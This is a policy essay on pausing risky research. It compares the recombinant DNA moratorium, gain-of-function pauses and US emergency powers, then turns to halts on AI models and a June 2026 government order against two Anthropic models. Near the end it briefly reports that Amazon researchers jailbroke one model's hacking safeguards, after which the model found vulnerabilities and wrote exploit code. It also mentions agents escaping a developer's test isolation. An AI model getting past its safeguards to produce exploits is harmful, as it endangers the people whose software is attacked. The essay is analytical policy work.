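The letter set a rough end point for the deferral, which would last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. The committee also asked for an international meeting early the next year. It wanted the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to appoint a committee to oversee tests of the hazards and write guidelines. The letter had no legal force, but the National Library of Medicine reports that scientists universally observed the moratorium.

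### Matching containment to risk

About 150 scientists from 15 countries met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed that most recombinant DNA research should go ahead behind suitable barriers. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) argued that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, starting stricter and changing as knowledge improved. They sorted experiments into four classes, from minimal to high risk, and called these "interim assignments" that could be revised up or down with later experience. A few experiments stayed off limits, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

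The NIH committee first met the day after the conference ended. NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976, in a form stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. They combined two kinds of barrier. The physical barrier was the laboratory itself, at one of four levels:

| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good practice, as in a hospital microbiology laboratory |
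| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain steps, and care to avoid creating aerosols |
| P3 | Air that flows inward, so that the whole laboratory works like a fume hood |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets with glove ports, airlocks, and showers on leaving |

The bacterium itself served as the biological barrier. At the lowest level, EK1, researchers used K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that is unlikely to colonise the human gut. EK2 required a weakened version, of which only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required animal feeding tests to confirm this. Using a weakened strain could allow researchers to work in a less elaborate laboratory, which gave them a reason to develop safer bacteria.

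Neither barrier was enough alone. A dense culture holds roughly 10^12 bacteria per litre, so if someone spilled a litre of an EK2 strain, about 10^12 × 10^-8 = 10,000 bacteria would survive. A ten-litre spill would leave 100,000, which helps to explain why the Asilomar scientists deferred experiments with more than ten litres of culture if the bacteria could make a harmful product.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Question of Risk*, written for Congress in 1981, describes a dispute over the burden of proof. People who demand evidence of safety would stop experiments until someone proves them safe. People who demand evidence of hazard would continue until someone shows that the experiments might cause harm. An experiment can show that poliovirus causes paralysis, but no experiment can show that recombinant DNA will never hurt anyone. By using a scale of containment, NIH could let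 work start without settling the dispute, and the work then produced evidence.

Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist who commented on the draft guidelines, thought this was too optimistic. *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules* records his argument that organisms would escape and that nobody could then stop the process, whereas people could stop manufacturing the pesticide DDT. The philosopher Daniel Callahan added that scientists had no moral duty to do the research but did have a duty to avoid harm.

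### How the evidence arrived and the rules loosened

Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director who issued the guidelines, judged in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that they were too strict almost from the start and clearly needed revision within six months. They stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years. NIH had promised frequent revisions but had written no procedure for making them, and its officials lacked the discretion to approve even minor changes. Environmental law also required an impact statement, which took until October 1977, and NIH's parent department held its own hearing before it released the new text.

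Fredrickson also blamed a narrow choice of experts. The molecular biologists who wrote the rules had consulted too few infection specialists, who knew how unlikely K-12 was to become an epidemic pathogen. Ray Thornton, a former congressman who later chaired the NIH committee, made the same criticism and said the first restrictions were "perhaps too severe", according to the National Academies' *Genetic Engineering of Plants*.

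The most direct test of the feared hazard, that bacteria could pass a viral disease to an animal, used polyoma. This virus infects mice very easily, so the experiment had a good chance of detecting the hazard if it was real. Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at NIH put the virus's DNA into K-12 bacteria and gave the living bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. As a baseline, *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979) reported that injected bare viral DNA was some 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at causing infection than the intact virus, and that mice that ate the DNA did not become infected.

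This experiment would not have been possible under the 1974 letter, because it linked an animal virus to a plasmid and the committee had asked scientists to defer such experiments. Opponents went to court in May 1977 to block it, and the government did not win the case until March 1978. A halt without an exception for safety tests would have left the hazard untested for as long as the halt lasted.

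NIH also paid for other tests. Researchers simulated laboratory spills, followed weakened bacteria through sewage treatment, and measured their survival in mice and human volunteers. Spending on these contracts peaked in 1978 at just over half a million dollars. Scientists assessed some other fears by calculation alone. Newspapers had suggested that bacteria engineered to make insulin might colonise people and upset their hormones. At a workshop in 1980, scientists calculated the effect using worst-case assumptions. They assumed that the engineered strain replaced all the *E. coli* in the gut and devoted 30 per cent of its protein production to insulin, and that the body absorbed every molecule. The bacteria would then supply 0.6 units a day, about 2 per cent of the 25 to 30 that a person normally makes. The result for interferon, an antiviral protein, was less reassuring. Under similar assumptions,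 the bacteria could release as much as the largest daily dose then used in cancer treatment.

At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. But in December 1979 a microbiologist on the NIH committee protested that weakened strains had survived in volunteers better than predicted, and that nobody had tested whether they passed genes to the anaerobic bacteria that dominate the gut. Some of the polyoma material had also infected mice when injected, though far less readily than the virus itself. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the experiments covered only one genus of bacteria.

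The revised guidelines took effect in January 1979 with a procedure for changing them. Anyone could propose an amendment. NIH published it at least 30 days before a committee meeting, the committee discussed it in public and voted, and an NIH official decided. Talbot reports that NIH then amended the guidelines about every three months. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, lists the main steps:

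- In January 1980, NIH lowered the physical containment for some experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80 per cent of all studies.
- In November 1980, it lowered containment further and changed what researchers had to report.
- In July 1981, it exempted K-12 work, along with a few other bacterial systems.
- In April 1982, it adopted a simplified version of the rules.

The committee did not agree to every request. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed in 1981 that the guidelines become a voluntary code. In February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for an alternative that kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

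By 1983, Talbot could cite ten years of experiments and millions of recombinant clones (bacterial lines carrying foreign DNA) without a demonstrated hazard. If n independent trials produce no harm, one can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of harm per trial is below about 3/n, or about three in a million for a million clones. The real limit was higher, because the clones were not fully independent and a slow disease such as cancer might have gone unnoticed, but experience on that scale was still strong evidence that the risk was low.

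The delay still changed who succeeded. Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard took its insulin project to a British laboratory at Porton Down in 1978 to work with human DNA under the strictest containment. Genentech, a new company, and its academic partners avoided the restrictions on human DNA by building the insulin gene chemically, and they were the first to make human insulin in bacteria. The guidelines loosened soon afterwards, but by then Gilbert's group could no longer be first. The practical effects of the restrictions were therefore only partly reversible, even though the restrictions themselves were easy to reverse legally.

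### Was Asilomar scientists regulating themselves?

Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that the scientists had been making public policy in private. That is a fair criticism of the Asilomar conference, where the people who wanted to do the experiments defined the problem as laboratory safety. According to the National Academies' account, the public was also worried about who should hold the power to alter evolution, a question the conference left aside. The original 14 members of the NIH committee were all scientists.

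It is less fair to what followed. Fredrickson insisted on a public hearing before he issued the guidelines, although many scientists resented it, and the department later enlarged the committee to 25 members, at least six of whom had expertise in fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month moratorium on P3 and P4 research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business. None of the members had a stake in the experiments or knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they came to nearly the same conclusion as the scientists, recommending that the research proceed under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions.

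Asilomar also left out biological weapons, but governments were dealing with those separately through the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into effect a month after the conference (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*).

Talbot counts 16 bills on recombinant DNA in Congress in 1977, and Johnson notes that some would have licensed researchers or banned the work until a risk assessment was complete. None of the bills reached the floor of either chamber. Without a statute, the NIH guidelines bound only laboratories with federal money, and private companies complied voluntarily. But the rules were also easier to correct, because NIH could amend its guidelines every three months without waiting for Congress.

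### The funding pause of 2014

The gain-of-function research discussed here alters a pathogen in ways that may make it more harmful or transmissible. Scientists do it to learn which mutations to watch for in nature and to develop vaccines. It became controversial in 2011, when two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in January 2012 and extended it to about a year.

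The US government paused new funding for some virus research on 17 October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, according to Relias Media's *Is It Safe?*. CenterWatch's *U.S. government institutes funding pause on gain-of-function research* reported that the pause covered experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible among mammals by respiratory droplets. The government also encouraged researchers who already had funding to stop this work voluntarily. The press first reported 18 affected projects and later 21. NIH eventually exempted about ten, including work on MERS that it considered important for public health.

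NIH had said the pause would last until a broad deliberation produced a new government policy. Unlike the 1974 condition for ending the moratorium, this one depended on officials completing a process, which they could do without learning whether the experiments were safe.

The deliberation appeared thorough. The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific wrote a risk and benefit assessment of about 1,000 pages for the government, which also commissioned a separate paper on ethics. The National Academies held two public meetings, and a biosecurity advisory board made recommendations in May 2016. Gryphon concluded that too little was known about human error in laboratories to predict how often accidents would infect someone, so it compared the risks of altered viruses with those of natural ones and did not estimate the absolute risk.

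The dispute centred on that missing number. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 of starting a pandemic. Fouchier replied that, given his laboratory's precautions, an outbreak should happen less than once in 33 billion years. Experience could not settle the disagreement. Even if ten laboratories worked for ten years without an escape, the 3/n rule would only put the annual risk for each below about 3 per cent, which is 30 times the higher of Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates. Researchers also could not test the risk directly, as Rowe and Martin had with mice, because that would mean exposing people to the altered virus.

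NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the halt on 19 December, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) introduced a new review framework. Under it, an HHS panel advised the funding agency on whether a proposal was acceptable and what changes or precautions it needed. Some researchers were relieved and planned to resume work, but experts interviewed for CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* said key questions remained, such as how to publish the results responsibly.

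Critics objected that the government had set up a review procedure instead of answering the question. The best reply is that further study would not have produced an agreed number, and that case-by-case review at least let officials reject the worst proposals. Outsiders could not easily judge the quality of that review. NIH could fairly claim that every step of the deliberation had been open to the public, but HHS did not name the reviewers who approved individual projects, and Lipsitch and Inglesby publicly criticised the secrecy in 2019. HHS lists only three projects reviewed under the framework, two of which had been subject to the pause.

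| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Gain-of-function, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Scientists, including some whose own work it covered | The US government, as funder |
| Length | About 7 months for most experiments | 38 months |
| Condition for lifting | Better knowledge of the hazard, or adequate containment | Adoption of a new policy |
| Evidence during the halt | Expert judgement, with direct tests only afterwards | Commissioned studies, without a direct test |
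| Researchers affected | Most resumed under containment rules | About half the projects gained exemptions, and others waited for a new review |

Even in the successful case, recombinant DNA, the halt itself produced little evidence. Scientists used the seven months to agree on precautions, which made it safe enough to run experiments under containment once the moratorium ended. Those experiments reassured NIH and showed that most of the precautions were unnecessary.

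### The renewed pause of 2025

In May 2024 the Biden administration published a broader oversight policy to replace the 2017 framework, effective a year later. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order titled *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. He told agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until the White House science office had written a replacement policy, which was due within 120 days.

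The scope was much wider than in 2014. The definition could cover any infectious agent or toxin, and included work that might make a pathogen resist treatment or infect new species. NIH asked the institutions it funded to identify their affected projects. In July 2025 the journal *Science* reported that NIH had suspended dozens of pathogen studies, including some on tuberculosis, which the earlier pause had not covered.

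The 120-day deadline passed at the start of September 2025 without a published policy. Nothing in the order lifted the suspension when officials missed the deadline, so the government's delay kept researchers from resuming their work. A sunset clause would have given officials a reason to act on time, because the suspension would have ended unless they renewed it.

### What carries over to AI training

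Campaigners for a pause in AI have drawn on both episodes. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, held an AI conference at Asilomar in 2017 and published the Asilomar AI Principles. In March 2023, its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter cited gain-of-function research as an example of work that society had already paused, and proposed that developers and outside experts use the time to write shared safety protocols. No leading developer announced it would comply.

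One reason is commercial interest. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that most recombinant DNA researchers of the 1970s worked in public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many biologists now worked for companies that put their commercial interests first. This objection applies at least as strongly to AI. Frontier AI developers already have customers, investors and rivals, but when the scientists met at Asilomar, there was no product to delay and Genentech did not exist.

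The government also had a means of enforcement that it lacks with AI. NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA research and could withdraw funding from anyone who broke the rules. Private investors pay for most frontier training runs, so a pause in government funding would barely affect them. A government that wanted the same influence would need a legal power, such as licensing or halt orders.

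A third difficulty is that AI has no agreed scale of containment. The P levels drew on methods that hospitals and military laboratories already used for known diseases. Anthropic published its own AI safety levels in 2023, loosely modelled on those for biological laboratories, but one company's scale does not bind the others. AI also has no accepted equivalent of the EK2 standard, which set a numerical limit on how many organisms should survive an escape and required data to support it. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 involved agents that OpenAI's test was supposed to isolate, so a developer's description of its own barriers is weak evidence that they work.

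The standard strain may be the hardest feature to copy. About 80 per cent of studies used K-12, so a few experiments on one bacterium could justify relaxing the rules for most of the field. AI developers build a new model every few months, and a test that shows one model to be harmless may not apply to its successor, which can have new abilities. A committee could still exempt classes of model, such as those that score below a set level on tests of hacking ability, but it would have to repeat the tests for each new generation and check that the score still measured the danger.

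Other parts of the 1970s system would transfer more easily to AI. A regulator could write the procedure for changing a halt before imposing one, which would avoid a delay like the two and a half years Fredrickson lost. It could allow safety tests on a halted model inside a secure facility, as NIH did with polyoma. It could also appoint people from outside the field, such as security engineers and specialists in industrial accidents, who might recognise both exaggerated and neglected fears.

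These methods would work best for dangers that testers can reproduce on a small scale, such as a model's ability to break into a computer network, and less well for a feared loss of human control over AI. As with an engineered pandemic, nobody could safely run the decisive experiment, and years without a disaster would change neither side's view much.

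## US emergency declarations that outlast the emergency

The 2025 suspension of gain-of-function research continued past its deadline because the order had no provision for ending it. In 1976, Congress had tried to prevent this kind of overrun by writing annual expiry and regular reviews into the law on national emergencies.

A president who declares a national emergency can use powers that Congress has placed in other statutes for crises. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, counts nearly 100 provisions whose only condition is the declaration.

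### How Congress meant emergencies to end

In the early 1970s, a Senate committee set out to study the national emergency President Truman had declared in 1950 during the Korean War, which it thought was the only one still in force. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025), the committee found that three others were too, concerning a banking crisis, a postal strike in 1970, and currency and trade controls in 1971.

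The act of 1976 terminated the old emergencies and gave future ones three safeguards, which POGO's *Fact Sheet*, from a group that monitors the federal government, sets out:

- An emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it.
- Every six months, each chamber of Congress must meet to consider a vote on ending it.
- Congress can end it at any time by a concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each chamber and no presidential signature.

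Congress also set a timetable for that vote. A committee has 15 days to report a resolution, the full chamber has three more days to vote, and the other chamber then follows the same steps. If Congress met these deadlines, a resolution could pass both chambers in 36 days. Representative Romano Mazzoli told the House that members were "consciously and deliberately forcing ourselves to come to grips periodically" with emergencies.

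Congress did not keep up the six-month reviews for long. In 1980 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee reviewed the emergency over Iran in two consecutive six-month periods and decided that it should continue. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of Congress or its committees discussing the end of any emergency again until 2005 or 2006. Both chambers now seem to treat a vote at the six-month review as optional. The act has no mechanism to enforce the deadlines, and each chamber can change or ignore them because the Constitution lets it set its own rules. By November 2026, the Iran emergency had lasted for 94 six-month periods.

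### What the Chadha ruling changed

In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case, the Supreme Court removed the strongest of the three safeguards, Congress's power to end an emergency by concurrent resolution. An immigration judge had allowed Jagdish Chadha to remain in the country after he overstayed his visa, and the House of Representatives, acting alone, passed a resolution overruling the judge. The Court held that Congress can change someone's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. A concurrent resolution to end an emergency was not presented to the president, so it was invalid for the same reason.

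The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a majority vote of both chambers. In 1985 Congress replaced that procedure with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the change, argued that little would be lost in practice, since a majority that disagreed with the president would reach an impasse under either procedure. He overlooked that the emergency now continues during the impasse unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override the veto, so a president can keep an emergency in force with the support of 34 senators. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, described the result as "effectively neutering" Congress's ability to push back.

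Congress voted to end the 2019 border emergency, but without the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. *Trust the Process* (Manne and Weinberger) records votes of 245 to 182 in the House and 59 to 41 in the Senate. President Trump vetoed the resolution the day after the Senate vote. On the same turnout, an override would have needed 40 more votes in the House (285) and eight more in the Senate (67). President Biden ended the emergency when he took office in January 2021, and Trump reinstated it on his first day back in January 2025.

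By February 2025, members of Congress had submitted 16 resolutions to end national emergencies, and one had become law. That resolution ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, three years after the declaration and about a month before Biden had planned to end it.

Courts offer a partial check. Diamond notes that judges often treat the existence of an emergency as a political question outside their competence, but will decide whether a statute permits the president's actions under that emergency. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down Trump's global tariffs because the statute he had invoked did not authorize them. The emergency he had declared over trade deficits remained in effect, and he renewed it in March.

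The statute, reproduced in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*, preserves actions already taken and penalties already incurred even after an emergency is terminated. If Congress used the same wording for AI, a developer fined for breaching a halt order would still owe the fine after the emergency ended.

### The emergencies still in force

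The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026. Judging by the renewals, at least 47 were in force on that date and 34 had ended. The status of the other ten is unclear, which may explain why totals differ slightly elsewhere, such as the 48 in the Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*.

The oldest US national emergency still in effect is the one President Carter declared on 14 November 1979, ten days after militants took American hostages in Tehran. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency (Little, 2025). The latest renewal, the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026), extends it to November 2027. The stated reasons are that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and that the two countries are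 still carrying out the 1981 agreements.

Most of the emergencies on the list are the legal basis for economic sanctions. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president freeze foreign assets only after declaring an emergency, so a government that wants to keep sanctions for decades has to keep renewing the emergency. The total of 47 therefore exaggerates how often the United States governs by crisis powers, but it is also evidence that the annual renewal has become a formality. When Trump extended his national energy emergency in January 2026, he offered no further explanation, according to Diamond.

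Automatic expiry has occasionally worked. Four of the declarations with unclear status, including one over the 2009 swine flu pandemic, have no recorded renewal or termination and should have lapsed after a year. An emergency over Russian uranium also expired, but a new declaration already protected the same property. One of the Iran emergencies technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the White House renewed it late.

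The emergency declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001 also continues. Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* quotes Julie Myers Wood, a former Treasury official, on the sanctions order that accompanied it. She wrote that nobody decided to make the system permanent, but "letting the authority lapse was unthinkable and reopening it was problematic".

Her remark suggests why officials renew by habit. An official who lets a power lapse may be blamed if an attack follows. If the official renews a power that turns out to be unnecessary, other people bear most of the cost, which is C in the earlier threshold formula. Because C is close to zero for the official, almost any probability of a real threat would justify, from the official's point of view, another year.

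### Stronger limits, and how governments avoid them

One way to change these incentives is to make emergencies end unless Congress acts. *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of “National Emergencies”* (Aftergood, 2019) described the ARTICLE ONE Act, which would end each emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it. To continue an emergency, the president would need a majority in both chambers, rather than the third of one chamber he needs today. According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers*, the bill passed committees in both chambers in December 2024 with one vote against, but nobody had reintroduced it in the following Congress. In November, *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (Somin, 2026) warned that presidents too often treat emergency powers as blank cheques. EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set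 Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026) reported that Somin and Joshua Braver want short expiry periods, congressional approval and closer review by courts.

Several states have adopted such limits. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites Michigan and Pennsylvania as states that settled the scope of emergency powers only after governors had used them against COVID-19.

A time limit in one emergency law achieves little if officials can find the same power in another. Michigan's 1976 emergency law required the legislature's consent to extend an emergency beyond 28 days. When legislators refused it at the end of April 2020, Governor Gretchen Whitmer relied on a 1945 law with no time limit. The Michigan Supreme Court struck down the 1945 law in October 2020 because it gave the governor too much legislative power. Within days, the state health department reimposed many of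 the restrictions under a separate public health statute.

Pennsylvania's highest court issued a ruling similar to *Chadha* in July 2020. It held that the legislature could not end the governor's COVID-19 emergency without giving him the chance to veto its resolution. Voters responded in May 2021 by amending the state constitution. A declaration now lapses after 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and the legislature can end it earlier by a simple majority, without the governor's signature. Legislators ended the COVID-19 emergency in June 2021.

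The new cap also ended Pennsylvania's emergency declaration over opioid overdoses, which the governor had renewed every 90 days since January 2018. It lapsed in August 2021 because the legislature did not extend it. More than 5,000 people in the state died of overdoses that year. The declaration ended for reasons unrelated to the danger, though much of the response could continue under ordinary law.

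In 2021, legislators in 45 states proposed more than 300 measures to restrict governors' emergency powers, Reason reported. Schwab (2026), in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, argues that most of the reforms that followed the pandemic paralyse governors without making them more accountable. He counts sixteen states that moved power from governors to legislatures. In Kentucky, for instance, a governor's disaster orders now expire after 30 days unless the legislature approves an extension, so legislators must be able to meet whatever the state of the crisis.

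### Whether sunset clauses end powers

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the September 11 attacks, with sunset clauses that would end 16 of its surveillance provisions at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. It kept expiry dates for the other two, which covered wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone and orders for business records, and renewed both several times.

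In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a government contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency was using the business records provision to collect data on most Americans' phone calls. Most of the public had not known about the programme, so earlier renewal debates could hardly have tested whether it was needed. In November 2014 a bill to end the bulk collection fell two votes short of the 60 it needed in the Senate. A similar bill passed in June 2015, a day after the provisions had expired. By then, senators who wanted to restore the other powers had to accept the end of bulk collection. Both provisions lapsed again in March 2020 after Congress failed to agree on another renewal.

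The sunset clauses therefore ended two of the sixteen powers, after more than 18 years. That is a poor record for clauses meant to make powers temporary. They are better at forcing a decision once new evidence has appeared, since without an expiry date the 2015 vote would probably have come later or not at all. A sunset clause on AI halts would need to come with disclosure, or legislators would vote on renewal knowing little more than they did at the start.

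Presidents have also used emergency declarations to get around sunset clauses. The law that authorised most US export controls expired repeatedly between 1983 and 2001 while Congress argued over its replacement. The Brennan Center lists six emergencies that presidents declared to keep the export rules in force. Trump renewed the last of them in August 2025, even though Congress had passed a permanent export control law in 2018. The government used export-control powers against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

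### Do emergency powers only grow?

Critics of emergency government often describe it as a ratchet, which turns in only one direction. They argue that in a crisis, a frightened public wants protection, legislators and judges defer to the executive, and the government gains new powers. When the crisis ends, the government keeps at least some of those powers because nobody has a strong enough reason to take them away. The next crisis adds more, and after several crises the executive is much more powerful than any single emergency could have justified. In City Journal's *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five*, Michael McConnell, a former federal judge, describes the years since 2001 as an era in which executive power has only expanded.

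The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule doubt that governments keep the power they gain in a crisis, as they argued in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003) and later in their book *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They accept that governments do gain power in a crisis, and generally think that courts should defer to them. But Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus ended after the Civil War, the government closed the Japanese American internment camps, and the courts of the 1960s protected dissent more strongly than those of 1918. Posner and Vermeule also ask what would stop calmer legislators from withdrawing a power that frightened ones had granted. If a power does outlast its crisis, it may have survived because people found it useful, in which case keeping it isn't a mistake.

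By the dates in the Brennan Center's list, 17 emergencies were clearly in force at the end of 2000, and 11 of those have since ended, though presidents replaced a few of them with other declarations. That is hard to reconcile with a strict ratchet. But presidents have declared new emergencies faster than old ones have ended, and the total in force has nearly tripled. Part of that growth reflects increasing use of sanctions, which governments might have imposed through ordinary laws.

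After *Chadha*, at least this statute has the mechanism that Posner and Vermeule found missing. A president can declare an emergency alone, but Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to end it over his objection. Once legislators are calmer, they may want the power back but lack the votes to take it. Legislators can design the procedure differently, as the states that tightened their laws after COVID-19 show.

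### Ackerman's rising majorities

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a procedure that makes an emergency harder to extend the longer it lasts. The executive could act alone only until the legislature could meet, or for about a week if it was already in session. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two-month extension would need 60 per cent, the one after that 70 per cent, and every later one 80 per cent.

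Ackerman was writing about the detention of terrorist suspects. If Congress applied his schedule to a halt order issued on 1 January, with two months for the first extension and every member voting, it would work as follows:

| Period of the halt | Approval needed | House votes | Senate votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 January | President alone | None | None |
| 8 January to 7 March | Simple majority | 218 | 51 |
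| 8 March to 7 May | 60% | 261 | 60 |
| 8 May to 7 July | 70% | 305 | 70 |
| Every two months from 8 July | 80% | 348 | 80 |

Under Ackerman's rule, 21 senators could end the halt from July, whereas under current emergency law 34 senators can keep an emergency going indefinitely. The border emergency would have failed its first vote under the rule, since only 41 senators opposed ending it. The rule would also give a president who expected to lose the July vote a reason to finish the investigation by June.

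The proposal assumes that an emergency usually becomes less serious with time, or that ordinary legislation can take over. Neither may be true of a dangerous AI model, which would remain just as capable months later. A halted developer would also need to persuade only 21 senators to end the halt, and those senators could demand unrelated favours for their votes. Congress could also replace the rule with a later law passed by simple majorities and signed by the president. In 2019 the House suspended the fast-track procedure for further resolutions on the border emergency for the rest of that Congress.

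### Applying these lessons to AI emergencies

In October 2026 the Cato Institute argued that states should write the rules for an AI emergency before one occurs. Many state laws define a disaster broadly enough to include any man-made event that threatens life or property. Once a governor has declared one, he or she can often suspend regulations and commandeer private property. The article warns that growing alarm about AI could make officials comfortable using these powers before any actual emergency. Its reforms cover four matters:

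- **Trigger.** A governor would need objective, verifiable findings, possibly from a technical body independent of the company involved. Public anxiety or a developer's internal warning would not be enough by itself.
- **Approval.** A declaration would lapse unless the legislature ratified it within a short period, such as 14 days.
- **Duration.** Every declaration would have a fixed term, and each renewal would require a new vote and new evidence.
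- **Scope.** The law would specify which powers apply to AI incidents and exclude the most sweeping, such as seizing property or suspending unrelated statutes.

The limit on scope seems the easiest to defend, because it reduces the damage from a false alarm without shortening a justified halt. Michigan's experience suggests that the limit would have to cover every statute a governor might use instead. Requiring an independent finding would guard against panic, but the finding would take time, and the developer may be the only one who knows about a problem in its first days. A legislature could therefore allow a very short halt on the developer's warning alone and require the independent finding for any extension.

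The main objection is that a fixed limit can end a halt while the danger remains. Cato responds to the common complaint about speed by noting that none of its reforms would stop a governor from acting in the first hours. But the model could still be dangerous on day 15, with the legislature deadlocked or out of session. The Texas legislature normally meets for 140 days every two years, and only the governor can call it back. Legislators who vote against an extension might also be objecting to the governor rather than judging the model.

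Cato could reply that legislators who believe in the danger can always vote to continue the halt, and that a halt which cannot win a majority after two weeks should end. This is reasonable when legislators have evidence of the danger. Requiring new evidence at each renewal is harder to justify for a halted training run, because a switched-off model produces no new incidents. The halt would tend to lapse whether or not the model was dangerous, unless the law also required someone to test the saved checkpoint and report before the vote.

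## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A Commerce Department order forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for eighteen days in June 2026, although the federal government had not declared an emergency. Customers were already using both finished models, and the order did not stop any training run.

### From release to shutdown and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic therefore offered Mythos 5 only to selected partners for defensive work, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5, the public version, had extra safeguards that blocked most requests related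 to hacking.

Within three days, officials learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, in Fable 5. The news reached them through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. With the safeguards bypassed, the model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code that demonstrated how to exploit one of them.

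David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The order arrived at 5.21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for any access by foreign nationals "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report.

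The order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off worldwide that evening. Its older models stayed available.

Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, that Mythos 5 could return to "certain trusted partners". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter also let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June.

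| Date | Event | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Release | Open to the public | Open to selected partners |
| 12 June | Commerce Department order | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Partial exemption | Off for everyone | Cleared for approved US organisations |
| 30 June | Withdrawal of the order | Cleared | Cleared |
| 1 July | Service resumes | Open to the public | Open to approved US organisations |

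### The case for acting at once

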